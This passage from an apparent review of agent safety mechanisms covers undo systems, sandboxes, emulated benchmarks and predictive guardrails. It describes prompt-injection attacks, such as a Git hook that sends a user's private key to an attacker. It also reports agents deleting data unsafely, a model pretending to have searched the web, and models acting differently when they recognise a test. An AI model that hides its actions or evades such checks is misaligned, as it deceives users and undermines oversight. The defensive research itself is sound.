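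This test's result depends on what the imitation contains. Suppose the real database automatically deletes a customer's orders when the agent deletes the customer. The reverse operation adds the customer back, but not the orders. If the imitation has no orders, the reversal passes the test and then fails on the real database.

For requests to outside services, GoEX keeps a table of reversals that have worked or failed. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong the first time it reverses a new kind of request. For messages such as emails, which nobody can reliably take back, GoEX limits which accounts the agent can use. If a user asks for a Slack message, the agent gets access to Slack but not to the user's bank. GoEX chooses the accounts by looking for the service's name in the user's request, so the agent can still send the wrong Slack message.

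Undoing mistakes saves the most effort when they are rare and fully reversible. Suppose 1 in 100 actions is wrong, checking an action takes 30 seconds, and undoing one takes 5 minutes. Checking all 100 beforehand takes 50 minutes, while undoing the wrong one takes 5. But checking would have been worth the 50 minutes if the wrong action was emailing a confidential file to a stranger, which can't be undone. The calculation also assumes that someone notices the mistake. The GoEX paper presents a design and does not measure how often users notice mistakes or how often the model's reversals work.

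*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a system that automatically undoes changes to a project folder when a command fails. The system runs read-only commands immediately and blocks any command on a list of destructive ones. Before running any other command, it copies the project folder. If the command ends with an error code, the system restores the copy. Otherwise, it keeps the changes.

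The system handled all 80 test commands as intended, 20 in each of four categories. But the error code shows only whether the command reported a failure. The change of Python version in the opening example could finish without an error, and the system would then keep it. The system can also discard useful work. A testing tool normally returns an error code when it finds a bug, so the system would delete any report the tool had saved in the project folder.

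Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without protection and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these times imply about 39%. Copying the 250 MB project takes most of the extra time, so an overlay would probably remove much of the overhead.

### Holding back what nobody can undo

Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix, which undoes some actions and holds others back. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The agent makes the reservations immediately because Atomix can cancel them later. Atomix queues the email and notifies the agent that it has done so. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. The hotel may still charge a cancellation fee, and its staff may already have seen the booking.

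In a test, Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not go out and released all 500 that should. This shows that the queue works when a developer has correctly labelled sending an email as irreversible. If the label is wrong, the email can go out immediately.

Mohammadi and colleagues also made 30% of tool calls fail at random in simulated customer-service tasks. With Atomix, an agent completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind, compared with 16 when it returned to a saved checkpoint and repeated its steps. Other methods, such as cancelling each completed step after a failure, completed at most two. Atomix was no better than checkpoints at recovering from these faults, but returning to a checkpoint cannot undo an email that has already been sent. Atomix does not check whether the agent booked the right trip, so an operator who wants that has to add a separate check before the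 transaction becomes final.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in a virtual machine and intercepts changes to the project folder and network requests at the machine's boundary, whichever program causes them. Atomix intercepts tool calls instead, so a script that the agent writes could bypass it.

Kairos uses a written policy to release, refuse or defer each effect. For example, it releases a request without sensitive data if the address comes from the user's own instructions, but defers the same request if the address comes from an email. Deferred file changes stay in an overlay. Deferred requests wait while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. Later, a person or a separate language model releases or refuses them. Kairos cannot defer a request to fetch a web page, because the agent needs the real answer to continue. It has to release or refuse that request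 before it is sent, since even the address of a page can contain a secret.

Hempel and colleagues give an example where waiting reveals an attack. An agent sets up a project by following an online guide. One step is to install a hook, a script that Git runs whenever someone saves a new version. Legitimate guides include this step too, so the policy defers the decision and the hook stays in the overlay. When the agent later saves a version, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an attacker. The policy blocks the request, and the judge now has clear evidence and discards the hook. This works without predicting what the hook would do, but if the hook had been written to wait a week, the evidence would not have appeared before the decision.

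On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 prompt injection attacks, Kairos lowered the success rate of attacks against a GPT-4.1 agent from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. When the team refused every deferred effect, attack success barely changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. The policy therefore provided nearly all the protection, while deferring effects and then judging them let the agent complete more harmless tasks. The experiment does not show how much the waiting helped, because it removed the waiting and the judge together, and a judge that decided immediately might have done nearly as well.

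Longer tasks lost more utility because later steps often needed something that Kairos was holding. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, those that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, compared with 62% for those that continued past two or more. In another test, an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, and 8.8% of the attacks succeeded. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the attacker's text in that document as authorised.

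The tools in these benchmarks are simulated, with no real files or network traffic to intercept, so Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that turned each tool call into an event for Kairos. The adapter gave Kairos the name and arguments of every tool, which it would not have at the boundary of a virtual machine. The attack results are therefore evidence about the policy and the judge, but they do not fully test the deployed system. The team did measure the delay in the virtual machine, at about 1.9 ms per file operation and 1.2 ms per network request.

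### Keeping failed attempts out of the agent's memory

Restoring a machine does not erase the agent's memory of what it did there, and Kairos cannot edit that memory. When Kairos refuses a held effect, it therefore notifies the agent, which might otherwise still treat the stand-in reply as real.

In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) built an agent for data analysis that keeps failed attempts out of both its files and its memory. The agent explores the data, runs some code and validates the result, then tries again if validation fails. Part of the validation uses a small language model to measure how likely the important lines of code are with and without evidence from the data. If the evidence makes little difference, the code may rest on a guess. For instance, a line that keeps only records after 2010 is suspicious if it is just as likely when the model is given no dates.

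On 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 64.0 with the same language model. With a stronger model, the gap narrowed to 77.4 against 74.2. In one of the six subject areas, the agent's score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 when failed attempts could stay in the files and memory. The test allowed them in both at once, so it does not show how much each matters. All these scores measure the quality of the analysis, not safety.

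### The cost of a real run and the need for a judge

| System | What happens before the decision | What waits | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | Commands change shadow files | Messages and other outgoing actions | Rules on lineage and permissions, sometimes a person |
| GoEX | The agent acts | Nothing, unless a database transaction stays open | The user looks at the result |
| Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing | The command changes the real project | Nothing | The command's error code |
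| Atomix | Reversible actions take effect | Emails, transfers and some local changes | Success of the steps, plus an optional check |
| Kairos | The agent works on an overlay | Requests that the policy defers | A policy, then a language model or a person |
| Agentic Transaction | Analysis code runs | Updates to the agent's files and memory | Errors, confidence scores and a language model's feedback |

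For local changes, these systems record what an action did instead of predicting it with a learned model, but someone has to set up the copy and describe the tools. To connect Cordon to another agent program, a developer has to list what each tool reads, writes and sends. Atomix needs a similar description, and if the description leaves out a resource that a tool changes, two agents can overwrite each other's work without warning. A world model needs no such list, but it may wrongly predict what an unfamiliar tool does.

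Saving and restoring the machine can take milliseconds, but a command that runs for an hour takes about an hour in the copy too. The command then has to run again on the real machine, unless the operator makes the copy's result permanent, as Cordon allows.

The judge also has to know what to look for. As in the Python example, a list of altered files does not show which programs have stopped working, so someone has to run them in the copy. A world model could help choose these tests. If it predicts that the package manager will fail, the operator can run the package manager in the copy to check. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary test instead of a blocked action. None of these experiments tested this combination, and it would still miss faults that the world model did not predict and the operator did not think of.

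## Tests of whole agents in emulated environments

Before releasing an agent, a developer can run it on many invented tasks in an environment where it cannot damage anything real, and count how often its actions would have caused harm. The estimated failure rate over those tasks can help a company decide whether to release the agent and how closely to supervise it. But the rate cannot be used to judge whether one proposed action is safe in the system's present state, which is what a guardrail has to do.

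A language model that predicts a tool's output can be used both to warn an agent about its next action and to replace the tool throughout a test.

### ToolEmu

Ruan and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). When an agent calls a tool, such as a bank transfer or a smart lock, their system, ToolEmu, uses GPT-4 to write the response that the tool might return, so testers don't have to build or install the tool. ToolEmu links research on world models with research on sandboxes, because its sandbox consists entirely of a language model's predictions.

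The tasks are harmless requests that leave out something important. In one example from *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to grant delivery access to Alice Smith but doesn't give enough information to identify the right person. ToolEmu's adversarial version gives the emulator a note on what each request leaves open and which actions would be risky. The emulator then creates a situation in which a mistake is more likely. It could return two contacts named Alice Smith, for example. Afterwards, a language model reads the whole record and grades the agent's safety and helpfulness.

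*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original results. ToolEmu had 36 toolkits with 311 tools, and 144 test cases covering nine kinds of risk. Even the safest agent of 2023 failed in 23.9% of cases. Human reviewers confirmed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were real-world risks. If that share also held for the safest agent, its confirmed failure rate would be about 16%, not counting failures that the grader missed. Reviewers did not confirm the other 31.2% of reported failures. The paper calls this a false positive rate, but it isn't the share of safe runs that ToolEmu flagged. Because the emulator steers towards danger, none of these figures estimates how often the agents would have failed in ordinary use.

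Bonagiri and colleagues later ran 12 newer models through the 144 cases and graded safety from 0 to 3. GPT-5 scored 1.78, GPT-4o 0.89 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.27. The team then instructed each agent to quit whenever it could not rule out harm or needed more information. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72% of the tasks. Across all models, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by only 0.03, although GPT-4o's helpfulness fell by 0.31.

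Emulated tests work well for comparing prompts, because the cases and the grader are the same for every prompt. The scores are harder to interpret. Bonagiri and colleagues used one of the models they tested, Qwen3-32B, as the grader, and scores on their scale cannot be converted into the failure rates reported in 2023.

### Real software in virtual machines

Other benchmarks run real software. OS-Harm (Kuntz and colleagues, 2025) builds on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks that agents carry out in virtual machines. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports that OS-Harm covers deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection, and unintentional harm by the agent. Chen and colleagues used it to test SafePred. If an agent deletes a file in such a test, the file really disappears from the virtual machine, but a language model still judges whether the deletion was harmful.

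*OSGuard* uses programs as judges instead. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan built it from 40 OSWorld tasks that their agent could already complete, making 45 riskier versions by changing the machine's state but not the user's instruction. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser also contains history from other sites. The agent can delete only the YouTube entries or take a shortcut and delete everything. A program then checks whether the YouTube entries are gone and the others are still there.

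The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed all 45 tasks, 17 of them unsafely. It did worst on tasks where it risked overwriting or deleting something.

OSGuard also has a separate test of single actions, which shows how much the two kinds of evaluation can differ. People labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The best guardrail, which used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of them correctly. But on the 58 actions from the riskier tasks, the four guardrails tested were right only 43% to 57% of the time, compared with 53% for a guardrail that allowed everything.

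When the best guardrail checked the agent's actions during the 45 tasks, unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. It made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. A developer who looked only at the 79.9% would have expected a much larger improvement.

### What emulation gains and loses

Real environments take a lot of work to build. *SpecOps* (2026) reports that OSWorld's 369 tasks took more than 1,800 person-hours, or about five hours each. Li, Fung and colleagues say an evaluation takes about 15 minutes with ToolEmu and 8 hours with a real sandbox.

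Emulation can also cover workplaces that no outsider could copy. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to imitate the software in 100 professional scenarios, including emergency triage, customs processing and train dispatch. Each environment consists of a set of rules, a list of tools, a starting state and a description of what each part of that state means. A developer can add a workplace by writing these four parts instead of a new program. The benchmark measures whether agents complete 382 tasks, not whether they cause harm, but safety tests could use the same method.

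Hu and colleagues exposed the drawback by changing the emulator. The same eight agents completed an average of 67.9% of tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the emulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. In the triage scenario, an agent had to discharge one patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms, the agent used one of them, and the grader marked the task as failed. In another scenario, GPT-5.2 left out the only employee qualified to take over an urgent ticket.

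This comparison favours Gemini 3 Flash, because Hu and colleagues had used it to create the tasks and to check that they were solvable. GPT-5.2's inventions were plausible, since a real emergency department may well have an empty room, but they were wrong because they contradicted the starting state that the test specified. In a safety test, such inventions could make an agent look either more or less safe than it is. For example, it would look safer if the emulator invented a backup that made deleting a database seem harmless, or a permission error that blocked a dangerous command.

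The choice of emulator affected agents' rankings less than their scores, at least for the two better emulators, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Tests with these two ranked 24 of 28 pairs of agents in the same order. An emulated test is therefore better evidence of which agent is safer than of how often an agent fails.

An experiment in *Gecko* (2026) compares the emulator's errors with the judge's. A language model read records of an agent using either real or simulated tools and judged whether the agent had succeeded at its task. It recognised 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both cases, so it mistook about one failure in eight for a success even when the tools were real. Better emulation alone would not have fixed this error, which is more dangerous than mistaking a success for a failure.

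Li, Fung and colleagues argue that less realistic tests make agents look safer. They contrast ToolEmu's 23.9% with OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in containers and found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of tasks that offered an opportunity for it. This is plausible, since an agent may fail to do harm in a crude environment because nothing works properly. But the two benchmarks used different tasks, models and definitions of harm, so the gap does not measure the effect of realism. To measure it, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks in both settings.

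### Building test environments at scale

The survey of agentic environment engineering by Li and colleagues divides automatically built environments into symbolic ones, which run on code, and neural ones, in which a trained model produces each response. Many are used mainly to train agents, but developers can also use them for tests. Agent World Model, for example, generates environments that run on code and a database, and EnvScaler writes the rules of its environments in Python. If an agent deletes a customer's record in such an environment, the record stays deleted, whereas a language model simulating the environment might mention it again later. The code can still be wrong if the model that wrote it misunderstood how the real service works.

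*MCP-Persona* (2026) addresses that problem by basing its simulated tools on observations of the real ones. Its developers checked 14 simulated tools for Lark, a workplace app, against 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. They restored the exact state before each recorded call so that any difference came from the tool's logic, not from different data. On two measures of text similarity, the simulated tools' responses scored about three times as high as those of a simulator based only on the documentation. That simulator returned generic error messages where the real service returned specific ones.

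Errors can go unnoticed when language models both write and check the tools. *SynthTools* (2025) uses one language model to emulate its tools and another to filter out faulty ones, with some human inspection. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests the emulators themselves by comparing their predictions with results verified by a program.

Developers have also begun to automate scenario writing. In *Beyond Task Completion*, four language models in turn write an instruction, a starting state, a program that checks the result, and examples of final states for testing that program. Once a task works, the system adds a hazard to produce a matching safety task. OSGuard's developers made such pairs by hand. In both cases, the pairs help to distinguish an agent that cannot do a task from one that does it unsafely. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates scenarios that deliberately include both safe tools and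 tools that exceed what the agent is allowed to do. All the tools are simulated, so an agent that picks a dangerous one changes only the test's own records.

### Zero failures in 300 tests

Suppose an agent passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

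(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so the agent would have to pass about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower it to 1 in 1,000. A 1% failure rate would still mean about ten failures in every 1,000 tasks, which may be far too many if each one deletes someone's files.

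The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the grader detects every failure. If the 300 tests are 30 scenarios, each worded ten ways, and the agent behaves the same way whatever the wording, there are only 30 independent results and the bound is 9.5%. If the grader detects only 70% of failures, the bound for 300 independent tests rises from 1% to 1.4%.

The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose 5% of users' machines have a system service that depends on the installed Python version, but none of the 300 test machines do. An agent that always breaks machines with such a service could still pass every test. More tests of the same kind would lower the calculated bound without revealing the problem.

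Results for real models can differ just as sharply from one kind of situation to another. Li, Fung and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 obeyed none of 50 prompt injections in one benchmark (95% interval: 0% to 7%). In another benchmark, where meeting a performance target could conflict with legal or ethical rules, its rate of serious violations was 24%.

Drawing tests from actual use can make them more representative. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 series. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies with a given kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release, then compared the forecast with the actual rate.

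The forecasts got the direction of change right 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

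Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because the files and services behind an old conversation may have changed. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues gave a tool emulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The emulator could run commands in the copy if they needed nothing outside it, and predict the results of the others. A language model was then shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the emulator lacked these aids. The simulated sessions therefore looked real to the model, but this doesn't show that the emulator's predictions were correct.

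Williams and colleagues also warn that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

Even a perfectly realistic sample can miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. Testers can include more of the dangerous situations and correct for this when they calculate the failure rate. That works only if the old conversations contain such situations, and a new model with new tools may fail in ways that no earlier user could have encountered.

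## Experiments that separate accurate prediction from good use of it

When a guarded agent still causes harm, the prediction may have been wrong, or the agent or the gate may have used a correct one badly. Most tests of guardrails record only the outcome, so they don't show which failure occurred. Two papers from 2026 try to separate the two. Qian and colleagues gave agents an exact simulator, which removes prediction errors, and measured whether the agents did better with it. Zhao and colleagues kept a guardrail in place and altered its predictions, in one condition replacing them with the results of real sandbox runs.

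### Agents with an exact simulator

Qian and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses ice to reach a gift without falling into a hole. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box permanently stuck. In a navigation task, it walks through rooms to find an object, and in PrimitiveSkill it moves blocks with a robot arm. On each turn, the agent chose up to three actions and either carried them out or tried them in a clone of the current environment. The clone returned up to three images, including one of the final state. An episode lasted at most 15 turns.

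Each model ran in three modes. In the first, the agent had no information about the clone. In the second, it could use the clone at any time. In the third, its instructions required a simulation before every real action. The published percentages imply 684 episodes per model in each mode.

| Model | Success without clone | Success with optional clone | Success with required clone | Episodes in which the agent used the optional clone |
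|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Across the nine models, average success fell from about 37% without the clone to 33% with optional access and 22% with required use. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did better with optional access, by one and two percentage points. Llama-4-Maverick used the clone in almost every episode, and its success rate fell by eight percentage points.

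The paper's abstract reports a loss of "up to 5%" when simulation is available or enforced, which understates these results. The figure fits seven of the nine models when simulation was optional, but Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost more, and GPT-5-mini lost 25 points when it had to simulate. The largest loss on a single task with optional access was 16 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on FrozenLake. The figure also fits a second set of tests, in which the models answered questions about pictures and could ask a video generator to show a scene after some change. Optional access changed no model's average on these tests by more than one point, and required use lowered it by at most four. The abstract's statement that some agents simulate in fewer than 1% of cases comes from the picture questions, whereas the lowest rate on the four agent tasks was 7%.

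Qian and colleagues also counted how often the clone "helped" (the agent failed without access to it and succeeded with access) or "hurt" (the reverse), but these labels don't show that the clone caused the difference. In the navigation task, Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the clone in one of 300 episodes, yet 46 episodes changed from failure to success and 47 from success to failure. At least 92 of these 93 changes must therefore have come from the different instructions or from chance.

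The net change over many episodes is more informative. With optional access, Llama-4-Maverick gained 79 episodes and lost 134. If each of the 213 changes were equally likely to go either way, the difference would typically be about 15, so a difference of 55 is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 gained 64 and lost 58, which is no evidence of an effect. Llama-4-Maverick's net loss could partly come from the longer instructions that describe the clone.

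GPT-5's results are more encouraging on the two tasks where a wrong move can be irreversible. With optional access, it succeeded in 57 of 64 FrozenLake episodes, up from 49, and in 9 of 64 Sokoban episodes, up from 4. Foresight should be most useful in such tasks, but the numbers are small. The pattern also does not extend to the other models, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 16-point loss was on FrozenLake.

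### Why exact foresight did not help

Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents' main difficulty was managing foresight, which means deciding what to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. In the agent tasks, they failed most often when acting on the result. They repeated the same actions, or kept making new plans without carrying any out. On the picture questions, agents often asked for a vague simulation and then misread the ambiguous image. They also tended to simulate only their first guess. If that guess was wrong, the generator could still produce a plausible picture of it, which made the agent more confident in its mistake.

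To find these patterns, the team read 60 cases and listed reasons why simulation helps or hurts. GPT-4o then assigned reasons to all the cases. Its main reason matched the human one in 49 of the 60. But GPT-4o had to give a reason for every change in outcome, so it may have assigned reasons to some changes that were due to chance.

Agents failed more often in episodes where they ran more simulations. This does not show that simulating caused the failures, because an agent struggling with a hard episode has more reason to simulate.

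A simpler explanation for part of the losses under required use is that each simulation used up one of the 15 turns. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate, it averaged 12.3 simulations in 14.4 turns per episode, which left about two turns for real actions, compared with 9.3 without the clone. GPT-5-mini's real turns fell from 7.2 to 3.6. GPT-5 often did not follow the instruction, kept 6.9 of its 7.7 real turns, and lost nine percentage points, far fewer than GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's episodes averaged 7.2 turns without the clone and 13.3 with required use, although the paper reports no meaningful difference in episode length between the modes. A compulsory guardrail that ran outside the agent's turn limit would not use up turns, so the result exaggerates the harm it would do.

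The instructions also described the simulation as "predictive, not authoritative", although on the agent tasks it was an exact copy of the environment. An agent that gave little weight to a simulated fall through the ice was therefore roughly following its instructions. A fairer test would include the simulation's reliability in the instructions and not count simulations as turns.

### Training agents to use predictions

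The agents in these tests had no training in when to simulate or what to do with the result. Agima, which generates pictures of what it expects to see, has such training. *Train An Imaginative Agent* reports a test of whether Agima uses the content of those pictures. Agima saw the real environment only once every five moves. In between, the researchers either left its own predictions in place or swapped them for other images.

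| Images between real observations | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agima's own predictions | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| Plain grey images | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| Repeats of the last real image | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| True images of what the moves would do | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |

The collapse with grey images is weak evidence on its own that Agima used what the images showed, because it had never trained with blank images and might fail on any unfamiliar input. The improvement with true images in Pacman is stronger evidence. Success more than doubled when only the accuracy of the images changed, so Agima must have used their content. In Sokoban, true images added only three points, which suggests that prediction errors were not the main obstacle.

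Accurate predictions thus helped Agima, a trained agent, far more than they helped Qian's untrained agents. But Agima had to rely on predictions alone for five moves at a time, while Qian's agents saw the real state after every real turn and could play without the clone. Agima had also trained on easier versions of the same games.

*Thinking with Imagination* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to decide when a simulation is worth running. The model answers questions about a space shown in a few photographs, and it can ask a simulator for a view from another position. In the first phase of training, it earns 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.02 for using the simulator, so that it doesn't stop using the simulator before learning how to use it. The second phase adds a comparison with a version of the model that must answer without the simulator. The reward rises by 0.1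 if the model is right and that version is wrong, and falls by 0.03 if the model is wrong and that version is right.

This training raised the accuracy of a Qwen3-VL model from 29.8% to 38.8% on MMSI-Bench, one of the picture tests that Qian's team used. Connecting the untrained model to the simulator could lower its accuracy. Some of the nine-point gain may come from practice on about 6,000 spatial questions rather than from better use of the simulator.

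Other researchers use a mechanism outside the agent to control its use of predictions. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) finds that generating extra views for every question wastes computation and sometimes misleads the model, so it argues for generating them only when needed. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), the world model gives each prediction a confidence score, and the program withholds predictions that score below a threshold. This rule is a drawback in a safety check, because the agent gets no warning if the world model is unsure whether a command will delete the user's files. A cautious check would treat that uncertainty as a reason to stop.

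In *ParallelWorld* (2026), a separate verifier, rather than the planner, compares outcomes and sends feedback. A program restores a saved state of the simulator before trying each candidate. This addresses the tendency to simulate a single guess, because the verifier always has alternatives to compare.

All of these methods are designed to produce correct answers or complete tasks. JANUS, the guardrail framework from Xiong and colleagues, is closer to what safety requires because its training rewards forecasts based on the verdicts they lead to.

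### Advice and enforcement

Zhao and colleagues tested newer models and measured safety directly. Their digital tasks come from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of workflows with rules about which tools, records and channels an agent may use. Their household tasks come from IS-Bench, where an agent must work safely in a simulated home. They compared agents without predictions, agents that could consult a predictor for advice, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate based on the prediction. The gate follows SafePred's design. In the main tests, the same language model was both agent and predictor.

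The safety score on the digital tasks starts at full marks and loses points for each broken rule, up to a limit for each kind of rule, so a score of 85 does not mean that 85% of tasks were safe. The completion score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Agent (safety / completion) | No prediction | Advice | Enforced gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
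| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, the enforced gate raised the safety scores of all four agents on the digital tasks, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. It also used many more tokens and lowered task completion for GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra.

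The paper gives no error margins, but it reports three separate scores for the Qwen agent without predictions (76.8, 77.4 and 78.8). Scores can therefore differ by two points by chance, with no change in method. Gemini's gain of 2.7 is barely larger than that, while the other three gains are well above it.

Advice was much less effective than the gate. It lowered the Qwen agent's safety score by 3.4 points when Qwen was also the predictor, by 5.9 with Gemini-3.7-Flash and by 4.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the gate, Gemini and DeepSeek raised the score by 2.7 and 3.7 points, respectively. One reason is that agents seldom asked for advice, consulting the predictor in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and at most 16% of household tasks. After a consultation on a digital task, agents changed their proposed action about nine times in ten, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe never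 exceeded 20%.

Agents also treated a forecast of no violations as permission to act. In one digital task, an agent had prepared a compliance report and consulted the predictor because filing is irreversible. The forecast listed no violations, so the agent filed the report. The benchmark then recorded a breach of a rule about access to related cases. Either the forecast missed the breach or it occurred in another step the agent had not asked about. An agent without predictions might have filed the same report, but a risk score of zero gives an agent less reason to check again.

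The household results are mixed. The main score here is the share of tasks that the agent completed with every safety check confirmed. The gate raised it from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini and lowered it from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM. The other two agents' scores fell by less than two points. The scores are also noisy. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor in the advice condition, yet it scored 22.0% there and 27.5% without access. This 5.5-point difference arose without any forecasts, which makes GLM's loss of seven points hard to interpret, though Gemini's gain is more than twice that difference.

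On average, a digital task used about 135,000 tokens without predictions (the baseline), 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with the gate, or 6.3 times the baseline. For household tasks, the gate used 3.2 times the baseline, while advice added about 2% because agents rarely asked for it. The extra tokens come from the predictions, from repeating the task history and rules in each request, and from the agent's revised proposals.

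A predictor may add little when the agent already foresees the danger. One agent without a guardrail reasoned that it should switch off an electric fan before cleaning it, and did. In a separate complaint workflow, an agent worked out that supposedly anonymous signatures could reveal who had complained. The guardrail in the main tests used the same language model as the agent, so it is likely to identify the same dangers.

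### Risk recall at longer horizons

To measure the forecasts on their own, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginning of recorded runs and asked whether a particular step would be risky. They asked about the proposed action and each of the next five actions for digital tasks, or each of the next two for household tasks.

For several models, risk recall fell sharply after the first step, although some recovered at later steps. Overall accuracy, which depends mostly on the many harmless steps, stayed fairly stable. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate software, had comparatively stable recall on the digital tasks when it judged a later step directly.

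The test is harder than a guardrail's job because the model must predict the agent's later actions as well as their consequences, and must place each risk at the correct step. Suppose an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a summary, publishes a version with people's names in it and then acknowledges that the job is done. Only the third step counts as risky. If the model forecasts from the first step and places the publication at the second, the test counts both a false alarm and a missed risk, although the forecast would have been a useful warning. The fall in recall is therefore partly a failure to predict the agent's choices and their timing.

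Zhao and colleagues also compared direct forecasts, like SafePred's, with step-by-step ones, and neither method was always better. For Qwen3.5-27B with the full rules, at the sixth step, the step-by-step method was more accurate, but the direct method caught more of the risks and so would be the better choice for a guardrail.

Access to the rules also mattered. Some predictors received the rules for the task, some received rules extracted from other tasks, and some in the household tests received only general safety advice. With the less specific rules, a model could have high accuracy and still miss many of the risks. A model may predict exactly what a message will reveal and still not flag it if it hasn't been told that the information is confidential.

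### False explanations, reversed verdicts and real runs

In the most informative experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the gate but changed the predictions. Normally, the gate uses a prediction's verdict, risky or safe, to block or admit an action, and the agent reads the explanation and advice when it has to revise a blocked action. In the irrelevant-text condition, the agent received a coherent but useless explanation, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In the inverted condition, the researchers reversed the verdict and the advice, so the gate blocked actions predicted to be safe and admitted those predicted to be risky. In the sandbox condition, the proposed action ran in a separate copy of the current state, and the verdict and explanation came from checking the actual result against the rules.

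| Qwen3.5-27B on digital tasks | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction with gate | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

In the irrelevant-text condition, the researchers replaced the explanation but left the verdict unchanged, so the gate still acted on the original forecast. The result shows that Qwen did not need a meaningful explanation to score well on safety, but it may still have needed the forecast. The paper describes the result more broadly, as a safety gain that persists under corrupted predictions.

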